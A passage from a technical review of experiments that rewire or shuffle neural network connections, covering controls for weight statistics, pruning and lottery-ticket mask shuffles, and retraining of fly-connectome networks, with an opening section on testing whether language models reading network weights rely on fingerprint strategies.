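| E2 | The edit preserves the listed statistics and changes the target in most networks | One arm loses the feature, the other keeps it, all other listed statistics match, and accuracy stays above chance |
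| E2s | The effect is specific to the chosen permutation | The damage is specific to losing the feature |
| E3 | The identity of the language model is certain | The researcher records the exact weights, masks and random seeds |

E2s came from an experiment on 60 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. C2 changed accuracy by at least half a percentage point in 49 of them. Accuracy after C2 had a correlation of 0.975 with accuracy after a random swap of two columns, so a language model could predict it correctly without following the particular rewiring. Some of the correlation may only reflect differences in the networks' accuracy before rewiring. Predictions for individual images depended much more on the particular rewiring. In the typical network, a random swap reproduced only 13.8 per cent of the predictions that C2 had changed.

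E1 and E2s gave opposite results. Weight statistics predicted a network's overall accuracy with an average error 39 per cent below that of a constant guess, as long as the training data included similar networks. Neither of two simple fingerprint strategies predicted the class of individual images better than always naming the network's most frequent class. The two strategies were right for 22.0 and 21.5 per cent of images, compared with 22.9 per cent for the most frequent class.

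None of the natural settings met all the conditions. A frontier model answered perfectly on the 24 small networks before and after C2. But fingerprint strategies were near chance on those networks, so the result couldn't rule out a fingerprint strategy that worked. The researchers also couldn't verify which model had produced the answers.

They therefore built networks in which a simple fingerprint rule works. A scripted reader that followed only this rule was right for 94.8 per cent of inputs on the original networks. On inputs where C2 had changed the answer, it gave the new answer only 5.7 per cent of the time. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, gave the new answer for 90.6 per cent of such inputs and the old one for 1.0 per cent. In a preregistered replication, it gave the new answer for 87.5 per cent and the old one for 0 per cent, and a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B,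 gave the new answer for 77.1 per cent and the old one for 4.2 per cent. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen showed no sign of using the weights. So C2 can detect a fingerprint strategy when the conditions hold, but it has detected one only in the scripted reader.

For topology, E1 is met if trained networks with more of the feature perform better or worse than others with similar degrees and weights. If they don't, the experimenter has little reason to suspect that the feature affects performance. The condition may be too strict, though, because a feature that every trained network shares could be essential even though it can't explain differences between them.

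E2s is also harder to satisfy in a topology experiment. Almost any rewiring may affect accuracy in much the same way. Individual predictions are a more specific measure, but two rewirings that preserve the topology, such as different column swaps, can still change different predictions. An experimenter could instead test whether rewirings that remove the feature share more errors with one another than with the matched rewirings. The result would still be ambiguous if the rewirings that remove the feature all happened to move the same few connections.

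Another safeguard is to try the design first on a network that certainly depends on the feature, such as one with a planted rule. On the ring network, for example, the experiment should show a difference of 12.5 points. A comparison between two random halves of the matched arm should show no difference.

### Features that can't be matched

Matching fails if the matched statistics determine the feature. In *Quantifying randomness in real networks*, Orsini, Mitrović Dankulov and colleagues (2015) give the example of a network of areas in the primate cortex that contains 66 per cent of all possible connections. Any network that dense has short paths, so the short paths need no separate explanation. Similarly, β₁ can't be the feature in a layered network that must stay in one piece, because the numbers of units and edges determine β₁.

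Degrees can determine a feature too. The extreme case is a perfectly nested mask, in which each sending unit's targets include all the targets of the next, so no swaps are possible. *The ambiguity of nestedness under soft and hard constraints* (Bruno, Saracco and colleagues, 2020) points out that preserving the degrees only on average doesn't help, because the original mask is still the only possibility. Networks that are close to perfectly nested have a few alternatives, but all of these are highly nested as well. *Breaking the spell of nestedness* (2017) attributes much of the nestedness in ecological networks to uneven degrees. The experimenter has to choose between removing such a feature and preserving the degrees.

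Orsini and colleagues arrange graph statistics in a series that starts with the average degree, then adds the distribution of degrees, the degrees at the two ends of each edge, and patterns of three nodes labelled by their degrees. Each addition leaves fewer graphs that match the original, until only the original remains. Matching only a few statistics therefore leaves other explanations open, but matching many may leave no rewired networks to test. In the six real networks they studied, fixing degrees, degree correlations and clustering was enough to reproduce many other properties closely.

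Egas Santander and colleagues ran into this limit in simulated cortex. They removed two-way connections from the largest simplices and, as a control, removed the same number at random. They could not make a control for the most extreme version, which removed every two-way connection, because a random selection of all of them is the same set. They also note that constructing a network with given numbers of simplices and two-way connections is an unsolved mathematical problem.

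A feature can also depend on where the large weights are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the feature consists of 40 connections of weight 1, and that all other connections in the layer have weight 0.5. Each connection that moves adds 2w² to ‖ΔW‖², so moving the 40 strong connections adds 80. Moving 40 weak ones adds only 20, and it would take 160 of them to reach 80. If the matched arm has to leave the strong connections in place, it can match either the number of connections moved or the size of the change, but not both.

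Sometimes the matched arm can rearrange the feature's own connections without destroying the feature, as the eight harmless swaps did in the ring network, so that both arms move the same weights. If no such rearrangement exists, the experimenter can either limit the test to the weaker part of the feature, for which comparable connections exist elsewhere, or estimate how damage grows with the size of the change and correct for the difference. This correction requires extrapolating beyond the sizes that the control covers.

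Researchers may also be able to compensate for side effects after rewiring. The simplest rewired cortical model that Pokorny and colleagues built had about 15 per cent fewer synapses than the original but almost the same number of connections. After readjusting the background input, they attributed a remaining change in correlations to the loss of higher-order structure. For a trained classifier, the closest equivalent is to retrain the rewired network.

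## Retraining layered networks after shuffling their connections

Retraining gives a rewired network the chance to fit its weights to its new connections. In a sparse layered network, the experiment has four steps:

1. Shuffle the mask between each pair of adjacent node layers at random, without changing the number of connections there.
2. Choose starting weights for the original and the shuffled network.
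3. Train both networks on the same task in the same way.
4. Compare their final accuracy over many shuffles and training runs.

Retraining a network after shuffling its connections avoids the immediate damage that makes a collapse after rewiring hard to interpret. But it tests whether other wiring can learn the task, whereas rewiring without retraining tests whether a trained network uses its wiring.

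A network can depend on its connection pattern even when its task doesn't require that pattern. In the hand-built ring network with four inputs, cutting the ring into two loops lowered accuracy from 87.5 to 75 per cent. If retraining can also adjust the constants, it could raise each hidden unit's constant from −1 to 0, so that the unit passes on the sum of its two inputs. Every input feeds two hidden units, so the hidden units' outputs add up to twice the number of inputs that are 1. With an output constant of −3, the result is positive exactly when at least two inputs are 1. The network is then right every time, whether its connections form one ring, two loops or any other pattern with the same degrees.

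Shuffling a whole mask preserves the number of connections in each layer but not the degrees. If the shuffled networks learn equally well, the task needed neither the original degrees nor the original higher-order structure. If they learn less well, the loss of either could be responsible, and the experimenter needs double-edge swaps to distinguish the two causes.

### Choosing the starting weights

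Let A(m, w) be the accuracy that a network with mask m reaches after training from starting weights w. The mask usually comes from pruning, in which a researcher trains a dense network (one with every possible connection) and keeps only the connections with the largest weights. The pruned network can then start training from three kinds of weights.

A shuffled network can start retraining from the trained weights, but this favours the original mask, which keeps the weights that training made large. A shuffled mask mostly selects weights that pruning would have removed, and it separates the large weights it does keep from many of the weights they were trained with.

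Retraining can also start from the weights that the dense network had early in training, or even from its initial weights. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin made the second option famous in 2019 with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that dense networks contain sparse subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that can match the dense network's accuracy when trained alone from their original initial weights. These weights are random, but the mask still depends on them because it comes from the training run that started with them. A mask can also raise a network's accuracy well above chance before retraining begins. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found masks that gave an untrained network 86 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 41 per cent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent.

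Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, followed this process in small networks that learn logical formulas. In one run, the dense network was 97.8 per cent accurate. They kept the largest quarter of the weights in its hidden layer and returned them to their initial values. The resulting network was 85.6 per cent accurate before retraining and 96.3 per cent accurate afterwards. They conclude that a ticket is a mask together with its initial values, not a mask alone.

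The match between mask and weights can matter even when the topology is the same. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained two dense networks, A and B, from different random weights. They pruned A to get a mask, applied it to B's weights from early in training, and trained B with it. They then matched each hidden unit of A to the unit of B with the most similar activity, reordered the mask accordingly, and trained B again. The reordered mask gave higher accuracy in residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the gap grew as the networks became sparser. Reordering hidden units only relabels the graph, so topology can't explain the difference in accuracy.

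The third option, fresh random weights, removes this bias. Let π be any reordering of the hidden units. Relabelling units makes no difference to how a network learns from the same data, so

A(πm, πw) = A(m, w).

Let π reorder the hidden units within each layer. Fresh weights within a layer are drawn independently from one distribution, so weights w and their reordered version πw are equally likely. Masks m and πm therefore have the same average accuracy over many fresh starts. If two masks differ in average accuracy, the difference must come from their structure, including which inputs and outputs they connect.

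Starting from fresh weights can also bias the comparison. Standard initialization methods set the spread of a layer's weights according to its width and ignore how many connections the mask leaves at each unit. If some units keep many more connections than others, they start with much stronger input. Shuffling evens out the number of connections per unit, which could give the shuffled network an advantage unrelated to loops or motifs.

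The cleanest estimate of the effect of wiring is thus the average of A(m, w) − A(m′, w) over fresh weights w and shuffled masks m′. The original initial weights count as fresh for a shuffled mask, which has no special relation to them, but not for the original mask.

### Shuffling the masks of pruned networks

The main evidence comes from pruning research that tested whether pruning methods identify important connections. Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, in which each mask entry switches the same connection on or off at every position in the image.

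Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, tested three ways of choosing a mask for a network trained from its initial weights. One was the lottery ticket method. The other two, SNIP and GraSP, choose the mask before any training. SNIP keeps the weights whose removal would change the loss most, and GraSP is designed to preserve the gradients that drive learning. They rearranged each mask within layers before training the networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy didn't drop for any of the methods in either ResNet-32, a residual network, or VGG-19, a convolutional network without skip connections.

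They then drew masks completely at random, using a simple formula that keeps a smaller share of the connections in deeper layers. The table gives average accuracy over three runs for ResNet-32, which reaches 94.62 per cent without pruning.

| Mask and starting weights | 90% of connections missing | 95% missing | 98% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket, initial weights | 92.61 | 91.37 | 88.92 |
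| SNIP, initial weights | 92.81 | 91.20 | 87.94 |
| GraSP, initial weights | 92.79 | 91.80 | 89.21 |
| Random, share set by formula, initial weights | 92.97 | 91.60 | 89.10 |
| Random, nearly equal share in every layer, initial weights | 91.78 | 90.06 | 86.52 |
| Largest trained weights kept, inherited in place | 94.14 | 93.02 | 90.83 |
| Largest trained weights kept, inherited but shuffled | 92.38 | 91.29 | 88.52 |

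The random masks did about as well as the carefully chosen ones, provided each layer kept a suitable share of its connections. Spreading the connections evenly across layers lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points, and reversing the formula so that deeper layers kept more reduced accuracy to chance. An experimenter who shuffles connections across the whole network could easily mistake this effect of layer density for an effect of topology.

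The last two rows show how much the inherited weights contribute. Keeping the trained weights in place gives 1.5 to 1.9 points more than the lottery ticket, which uses the same kind of mask. Shuffling these weights among the existing connections cancels the gain. Su and colleagues conclude that the architecture of such a network can't be changed at random without a loss, but in this test they moved only the weights and kept the mask the same. The loss of about two points is therefore an effect of weight placement.

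### Masks chosen before and after training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, ran a similar test on more methods and larger datasets. They chose masks at initialisation with SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning. SynFlow scores a connection by multiplying the absolute weights along each path through it and adding up the products. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights. They tested ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, and ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, with three. They also ran a few of the tests with ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet.

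Shuffling the masks within each layer never lowered accuracy in these networks, and sometimes raised it. But it did lower accuracy when networks were pruned by magnitude after training and kept their trained weights. ResNet-20 could lose up to 73.8 per cent of its weights and still match the full network's accuracy, but only up to 49 per cent when the masks were shuffled.

For magnitude pruning at initialisation, the result follows almost from the definition. The initial weights in a layer are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the largest ones are equally likely to occupy any set of positions of a given size. The mask within each layer is therefore already random, and shuffling it produces another mask of the same kind without destroying any special wiring.

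SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow use more information, but apparently little of it concerns the task. When Su and colleagues chose masks using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the networks on the real data, SNIP and GraSP did as well as before. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, offer a partial explanation. In two networks, shuffling the masks changed the distribution of the surviving weights much less than random pruning across the whole network. But random pruning also changes how many weights each layer keeps, so the comparison doesn't show that the distribution of weights preserves accuracy.

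After training, the size of a weight reflects what the network has learned, so magnitude pruning can choose connections based on that learning. Frankle and colleagues pruned networks at different points in training and found that masks from magnitude pruning became sensitive to shuffling after about 5,000 steps in ResNet-20, 10,000 in VGG-16 and 4,000 in ResNet-18. These points are between 5 and 16 per cent of the way through training.

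Shuffling also separates the mask from its trained weights, so this sensitivity doesn't show that the wiring matters. As a control, Frankle and colleagues kept the original mask but gave it fresh random weights. In ResNet-20, this lowered accuracy about as much as shuffling did. In VGG-16, at the one sparsity they tested throughout training, the shuffled mask did better than the original mask with fresh weights, and in ResNet-18 it did worse.

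These results are close to the cleanest comparison, although the networks with shuffled masks still started retraining from trained weights. Those weights probably gave them little advantage, because randomly pruned networks reached the same accuracy however long they had trained before pruning. If so, the original wiring clearly helped only in ResNet-18, and even there the benefit may have come from the node degrees.

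The same reasoning explains an apparent conflict between the two studies. The lottery tickets of Su and colleagues also came from magnitude pruning after training, yet they kept their accuracy when shuffled. Those tickets were retrained from their initial weights, whereas the networks that Frankle and colleagues pruned after training were retrained from their trained weights. The effect of shuffling a mask therefore depends on the weights from which retraining starts.

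### Fully connected networks on MNIST

Convolutional networks might tolerate shuffling because they reuse each weight across the image. Frankle and colleagues therefore tested LeNet-300-100, a strictly layered network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, on MNIST. Each weight in its first layer belongs to one pixel, so shuffling the mask can disconnect informative pixels and connect blank ones.

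For masks chosen at initialisation, shuffling reduced accuracy only at the highest sparsities, where accuracy was already starting to fall steeply, and magnitude-pruned masks were not affected at all. When networks were pruned by magnitude after training, shuffling reduced accuracy at much lower sparsities. A plausible explanation is that a moderately sparse network still has many connections from each informative pixel after a shuffle, but a very sparse one may have none. The loss of accuracy would then be due to which pixels are connected rather than to topology.

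MNIST may be too easy to reveal much more. At lower sparsities, all the pruning methods reached similar accuracy, and even pruning after training was only a fraction of a percentage point better. Frankle and colleagues warn that results on MNIST often don't carry over to larger tasks.

### Newer masks and transformers

Frankle and colleagues left open whether any method could find a mask at initialisation whose particular connections matter. Arora and Teuscher (2025) describe one, Concrete Ticket Search, in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*. SNIP and similar methods score each weight separately, but Concrete Ticket Search chooses the connections together. It freezes the weights, gives each one a probability of staying in the network, and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent. The masks take values between 0 and 1 during the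 search so that gradients exist. The method then keeps the most probable connections. The best version chooses them to make the sparse network's outputs resemble those of the dense network.

Arora and Teuscher tested ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with three seeds for each result. With 1.44 per cent of its weights left, ResNet-20 reached 80.26 per cent accuracy using the new masks, compared with 67.73 per cent using SNIP and 70.18 per cent using SynFlow. The new masks consistently did better than their shuffled versions, especially in very sparse networks, whether they were chosen at initialisation or after a short period of training.

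So shuffling sometimes lowers the accuracy of masks chosen at initialisation. But the method selects each mask to work with one particular set of frozen weights, so we should expect shuffling to lower accuracy even if topology is irrelevant. Arora and Teuscher also kept these masks but drew new weights, which lowered accuracy too. At least part of the masks' advantage therefore depends on the match between mask and weights.

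A similar pattern appears in a transformer. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) pruned ResNet-18, VGG-11 and a small vision transformer, ViT-tiny, in 20 rounds until about 1.2 per cent of the weights remained. They used both ordinary networks and Bayesian ones, whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers. At each level of sparsity, they retrained the winning ticket on CIFAR-10 after either shuffling its mask within each layer or drawing new starting weights.

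In the two convolutional networks, shuffling the mask or redrawing the weights left accuracy close to the winning ticket's. The original mask with new weights did slightly better than the shuffled mask with the initial weights. This is the cleanest comparison above, so the small gap could be an effect of wiring, though degrees could also explain it. In ViT-tiny, only the original mask with its initial weights performed well. Shuffling the mask and redrawing the weights were about equally harmful, so the original wiring seems to have had little value without its weights.

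The error bars in this study come from repeated predictions by the same trained Bayesian networks, not from repeated training, so the small gap in the convolutional networks may be due to chance. ViT-tiny is far smaller than a modern language model, and Arora and Teuscher leave language tasks to future work.

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that random masks are sufficient for fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning. But these masks only select which weights training may change. All the other weights stay in the network at their earlier values, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can learn with different wiring.

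### Interpreting recovery and failure

If a shuffled network recovers the original accuracy after retraining, the wiring features that the shuffle removed weren't necessary for learning the task to that level. In the ring example, it would be wrong to conclude that the original network ignored its wiring, because the retrained network solves the task in another way. Bebchuk and Shavit saw this in their small networks, where dense training and sparse retraining reached similar accuracy with quite different internal codes for the same formula.

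Recovery can also have a trivial cause. A pruned network may contain connections that aren't on any complete path from input to output, and a shuffle may reconnect them. The shuffled network then has more working weights than the original, which could hide the harm from losing useful wiring. To check, Frankle and colleagues set every remaining weight to 1, fed in an input of all ones and looked for weights with zero gradient. At the highest sparsities where pruning after training still matched full accuracy, shuffling increased the number of working weights by at most 0.26 per cent. Reconnection therefore can't explain why shuffling did no harm at those sparsities.

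SynFlow often removes whole units. In ResNet-20 at 73.8 per cent sparsity, it removed 31 per cent of the convolutional channels (the counterparts of units), and shuffling reduced this to 1 per cent. At extreme sparsities, the shuffled networks were more accurate than the originals. The wiring therefore affected accuracy, but degree, a lower-order property, explains the effect, since a unit that has lost all its connections has degree zero.

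If a shuffled network fails to recover, the experimenter has to rule out several explanations before blaming the loss of a topological feature:

- The original mask may fit its starting weights. Training both masks from fresh weights tests this.
- The shuffle may have disconnected units or informative inputs. The gradient check finds weights that can't affect the output, and a count of connections from each input shows which inputs have lost theirs.
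- The shuffle may have changed the degrees. Repeating the experiment with double-edge swaps tests this.
- The training method may suit the original network better. A different learning rate or a longer run may close the gap.

Even if the gap survives all these checks, it shows only that the original wiring helps this training method learn the task. The shuffled network might still be able to represent an equally good solution that training fails to find. The same limits apply to connectome-based networks, although their wiring has more features that an experimenter can remove.

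### Training curves, seeds and budgets

Final accuracy alone doesn't show how a difference between the original and shuffled networks arose. If the original network is more accurate before the first training step, its mask probably fits its starting weights. If both start with the same accuracy and the shuffled network improves more slowly but is still closing the gap when training ends, the wiring may affect the speed of learning more than the final result. A gap that remains after both curves have flattened is better evidence of a lasting disadvantage, although it can also occur because training got stuck.

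Several seeds are necessary because both the shuffle and the training run are random. The experimenter should vary them separately, by training several shuffled masks from several sets of starting weights. In the table for ResNet-32 at 95 per cent sparsity, the random masks scored 0.23 points higher than the lottery tickets. With three runs each and standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.28, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is roughly −0.4 to +0.8 points. These results rule out a large drop in score from random wiring, but not a drop of a few tenths of a point.

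Averages can also hide failed runs. In VGG-19 at 98 per cent sparsity, the SNIP networks of Su and colleagues averaged 81.37 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 18.17, while the random masks averaged 92.45 with a standard deviation of 0.22. When Frankle and colleagues repeated a SNIP experiment with VGG-19 at the same sparsity, training diverged in three of five runs. Experimenters should report how often training fails as well as the accuracy of successful runs.

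Equal training budgets matter most when the starting weights differ. If one network inherits weights from a full training run and another starts from fresh weights, training each for one more run leaves the second with half as much total training. Frankle and colleagues repeated the whole learning-rate schedule after pruning, regardless of when they pruned, so that every pruned network had enough training to converge.

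The training budget must also be large enough for a difference to appear. The original SNIP paper reported 91.7 per cent accuracy for the full VGG-16 network and 92.0 per cent with 97 per cent of its weights removed. Frankle and colleagues obtained almost the same accuracy for the pruned network, 92.1 per cent, but trained the full network to 93.6 per cent, so pruning lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. A poorly trained original network could make shuffled wiring look harmless in the same way.

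## Retraining networks whose wiring can contain cycles and cliques

A recurrent network, whose connections can lead back to units the signal has already passed, can contain the directed cycles and larger directed cliques that a strictly layered network lacks. A feedforward network with skip connections can contain only the cliques. In both kinds of network, an experimenter can remove higher-order structure, retrain, and see whether the network learns less well.

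Suppose a network has two paths from input to hidden unit to output, x₁→h₁→y₁ and x₂→h₂→y₂, and skip connections x₁→y₁ and x₂→y₂ that complete two directed cliques of three units. A double-edge swap replaces the skip connections with x₁→y₂ and x₂→y₁. Both cliques disappear, and the six edges now form one unfilled loop, so β₁ rises from 0 to 1. Every unit keeps its in-degree and out-degree, and every output still has one direct route from an input and one through a hidden unit. But each output used to depend on one input and now depends on both, so the rewired network can learn tasks that the original can't, such as making y₁ the sum of x₁ and x₂.

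This swap exchanged two edges between the same two node layers, so unlike a swap that ignores layers, it did not change the network's depth.

Results from these networks don't concern strictly layered ones. Unrolling a recurrent network in time shows how the two are related. We draw a new copy of every unit at each time step, and each edge i→j leads from the copy of i at step t to the copy of j at step t + 1. The unrolled graph is strictly layered, so it contains no directed cliques, whatever the original wiring. The clique a→b, b→c, a→c becomes two routes from a to c, one of which takes a step longer, and a cycle becomes a route from a unit to a later copy of itself. Every step also uses the same weights, so moving one edge changes the calculation at every step. An ordinary layered network has separate weights in each layer and no later copies of its units, so evidence that cycles help a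 recurrent network doesn't carry over to layered networks.

### A fly-vision model after a few training steps

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, tested a recurrent model of the fruit fly's visual system. Its wiring comes from a connectome and has 45,669 nodes and 1,513,231 edges, of which 12,380 are self-loops. The nodes and edges share 734 trainable parameters and 2,959 fixed ones. The task is to identify the direction of a moving visual edge from a linear readout of the model's central cells. The 12 stimuli combine six directions with two brightness levels.

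Dhiman began with a weak comparison and then removed its flaws one at a time. At first, the connectome network and its control both started from parameters trained on the connectome's wiring, and the control was wired at random, matching the connectome only in its number of nodes, edges and self-loops. Next, both networks started from the same random parameters. Finally, Dhiman replaced the random control with one made by double-edge swaps, which kept every node's degrees. The table gives the control's value minus the connectome's, so a positive number means the connectome did better. Activity is the average absolute output of the units, and lower activity counts as more efficient.

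| Starting parameters | Control | Loss, 5 steps | Loss, 10 steps | Activity, 5 steps | Activity, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the connectome | Random | +0.184 | +0.058 | +1.206 | +0.640 |
| Shared, random | Random | −0.002 | −0.002 | +0.032 | +0.020 |
| Shared, random | Degree-preserving | +0.0003 | −0.002 | −0.011 | −0.009 |

The large gaps in the first row arose because the parameters had already adapted to one of the two wirings, which is also why a pruned network that keeps its trained weights has an advantage. Once both networks started afresh, the difference in loss disappeared. The shared starting parameters removed about 97 per cent of the activity advantage, and the degree-preserving control, which Dhiman credits with removing it, removed only the remainder. Five separately rewired graphs, each trained with three random seeds, had an average loss of 0.517 after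 five steps, compared with 0.516 for the connectome.

So the first comparison was misleading, but the later ones are only weak evidence that the wiring doesn't matter. Training lasted only 5 or 10 steps, and the networks may have learned almost nothing by then. The correct answer is a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). A readout that always output (0, 0) would have a mean squared error of 0.5, slightly better than the losses above, if the software averages the error over the two coordinates, which is a common default. The paper's formula adds the two errors instead, which would give the constant output a loss of 1. If neither network had learned the task, equal losses can't show which wiring is better for learning it.

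The degree-preserving controls also kept most of the original wiring. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps per graph, about 0.17 per edge. Each swap moves two edges, so if the swaps pick edges at random, an edge stays in place with a probability of about e^(−0.33), or 72 per cent. All three edges of a directed clique stay in place with a probability of about 0.72³, or 37 per cent. The small number of swaps can't be the main reason the loss gap vanished, though, because the random controls replaced nearly every edge and also matched the connectome's loss.

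Rewiring is also hard to interpret here because edges between the same types of neuron share parameters. A rewired edge gets a new target but keeps its parameters, so it can end up connecting one pair of neuron types with parameters meant for another. Dhiman acknowledges that the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of topology from this side effect. Two further controls with more regular wiring, a small-world network and a ring lattice, became numerically unstable before Dhiman could compare them.

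### A whole fly connectome that learns to add

In October 2026, *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* reported a much more thorough rewiring followed by much longer training, and the fly's wiring clearly outperformed the rewired controls. The network has 166,700 neurons and about 25.6 million edges, each with its own trainable weight. The weights start at random values that don't depend on how many synapses each connection has in the fly. Only the wiring comes from the animal, so neither weight placement nor earlier training can favour it. In the controls, five successful swaps per edge left about 0.6 per cent of the original edges in place.

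One task was to add two whole numbers with a sum of at most 100. The researchers trained the networks on 3,584 of the 5,151 possible expressions and tested them on 792 others, keeping expressions such as 38 + 45 and 45 + 38 in the same group. Four training runs with the fly's wiring averaged 92.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.9 per cent for eight runs on three rewired graphs. The runs with the fly's wiring ranged from 78.8 to 99.1 per cent, all above the best rewired run, at 72.5 per cent.

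The other task used a 100-word vocabulary to describe simulated events on the fly's legs, such as strong pressure on the right middle leg followed by weak movement on the right front leg. In the main test, the network received two scenes that differed only in the order of events, along with a description of each. It succeeded if it gave each correct pairing a higher probability than either incorrect one. Random guessing would succeed one time in six.

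With the standard choice of input and output nodes, the fly's wiring succeeded in 71.4 per cent of cases. Twenty rewired graphs averaged 46.6 per cent, and the best reached 58.9 per cent. If the fly's wiring were no different from the others, it would rank first among the 21 graphs with a probability of 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. The researchers also tried four placements of the word inputs and outputs, each with four rewired graphs. The fly's wiring had an average advantage of 17.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 11.4 to 24.9.

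Some of this advantage might come from how the researchers trained the networks. They chose the training settings at the standard placement, where the gap between the fly's wiring and the four rewired graphs was 26.4 points, compared with 11.6 to 16.3 at the other three placements. If they chose the settings by how well the fly's wiring performed, the settings may suit it better than the rewired graphs. They also stopped training every language network after four million tokens (words and symbols), so the rewired ones may just learn more slowly. Slower learning is less likely to explain the addition result, because those networks trained for up to 100 passes through the data and stopped early only if they had ceased to improve.

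Scores also vary widely by chance between training runs. One rewired graph scored from 37.5 to 58.9 per cent in three runs, so the spread among the 20 graphs is partly due to differences between runs. The fly's wiring was more consistent on this task and averaged 71.0 per cent over three runs, so its high rank was not due to one lucky run.

The researchers measured some of what the rewiring had changed:

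| Property | Fly's wiring | Rewired graphs, average |
|---|---|---|
| Edges that belong to a two-way connection | 29.9% | 0.5% |
| Neurons in the largest group whose members can all reach one another | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Shortest path from word inputs to an output | 1.51 steps | 1.51 steps |
| Shortest path from sensory neurons to an output | 2.55 steps | 1.38 steps |

Access to the outputs can't explain the results, because every output was reachable in all the graphs. The shorter sensory paths might affect the language task, but they can't explain the addition result, because the numbers enter at randomly chosen nodes, not the sensory neurons. Two-way connections, which are cycles of two neurons that can pass a signal back and forth, could matter for both tasks. The rewiring reduced the number of edges in these cycles from about 7.6 million to about 130,000.

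But the swaps also disrupted larger cycles, communities of densely connected neurons and, very probably, cliques, though the diagnostics don't count cliques. Swaps can change the eigenvalues of the weight matrix too, which affected how much wiring seemed to matter in reservoir networks. The experiment is good evidence that the fly's degrees alone don't explain its advantage, but it doesn't identify the feature that does. The researchers suggest further null models that preserve two-way connections, communities or sensory path lengths.

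A fully connected recurrent network with about the same number of weights scored 8.7 per cent on the language test after training, which is below chance, so the number of weights alone does not explain the fly network's success. But this control had only 5,058 units, about 33 times fewer than the fly network, so it could store far less information in its activity. The rewired graphs are the better comparison because they match the fly network in both the number of weights and the number of units.

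The disagreement with Dhiman may come from differences between the two models in training time, task or how freely the weights can adapt, since one model adjusts 734 shared parameters and the other 25.6 million separate ones. Training time is the most obvious explanation, because a difference in learning has little chance to appear in 10 steps.

### Partial and full shuffles of the fly's compass

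*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, also from October 2026, includes a pilot experiment on the fly's 434-neuron heading circuit. It used three kinds of wiring: the real one, a 25 per cent degree-preserving shuffle, and the maximal shuffle that moved 70 per cent of the connections. The researchers trained a separate network on each wiring to remember a heading after the cue disappeared. Training adjusted the input and readout settings and one gain for each neuron or for each cell type. Each gain multiplied all the outgoing weights of its neuron or type, so training couldn't adjust connections separately.

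The table shows average errors in degrees, calculated from the individual runs. Guessing gives 90°. The averages leave out two failed runs, both with errors of about 88°.

| Gains | Wiring | Error after 40 steps | Error after 200 steps | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per neuron | Real | 0.6 | 4.9 | 1 of 3 |
| One per neuron | 25% shuffle | 4.0 | 15.8 | 0 of 3 |
| One per neuron | Maximal shuffle | 1.6 | 5.5 | 0 of 3 |
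| One per cell type | Real | 1.2 | 17.7 | 1 of 3 |
| One per cell type | 25% shuffle | 7.9 | 29.7 | 0 of 3 |
| One per cell type | Maximal shuffle | 3.2 | 7.5 | 0 of 3 |

Every maximally shuffled network held its heading better than every 25 per cent shuffled network with the same kind of gains. The real wiring had the lowest average error after 40 steps, but after 200 steps the maximal shuffle did better with cell-type gains. The researchers had decided before the main experiment to exclude failed runs. Counting those runs would raise the real wiring's average error at 40 steps to about 30°, by far the worst of the three, so which wiring looks best depends on the exclusion.

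The main experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the pilot, because the researchers did not rerun the shuffled controls they had registered in advance. An earlier, unpublished study by one of them also found that shuffles of 25 to 60 per cent did more harm than maximal ones. In that study, the real wiring beat 24 of 30 degree-preserving rewirings at holding a heading (p = 0.23), which isn't enough to establish an advantage. All 30 rewirings beat the real wiring at another task, updating the heading as the fly turns, when the turning signal reached both sides of the circuit equally.

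If the pattern is real, damage after retraining doesn't always grow with the amount of rewiring. An experimenter who removed a quarter of a structural feature and extrapolated could therefore be badly wrong about the effect of removing all of it. The researchers offer a possible explanation. In networks with real wiring, the activity patterns for different headings form a round ring, which is a shape in the network's activity and not a hole in its wiring graph. In maximally shuffled networks, they form a distorted loop that still works over short periods. A partial shuffle may break the ring without leaving a usable loop.

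The earlier study also moved selected connections. Moving one-way connections equal to 10 and 20 per cent of all connections raised the error to 13.4° and 18.5°, while moving the same numbers of two-way connections gave errors of only 2.0° and 1.5°. The study traced this difference to changes in the strength of whole pathways, which the two kinds of rewiring had affected differently even though they moved equal numbers of connections. The larger errors are therefore not enough to show that one-way connections are essential to the circuit.

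No two flies have the same wiring, so real flies provide another comparison. The researchers trained networks on connectomes from four flies, and those that learned the task had errors of 0.3° to 1.6° after 40 steps. They measured the distance between two wirings by how connection strength depends on the difference between neurons' compass positions. By this measure, a 25 per cent shuffle differed from the original by 0.149, and the other three flies differed from the original by 0.117 to 0.212. Networks learned the task less accurately with the shuffled wiring, even though it was no further from the original than some other flies' wiring. The kind of change therefore probably matters as well as the amount, although the measure is coarse and could miss much of what the shuffle disrupted.

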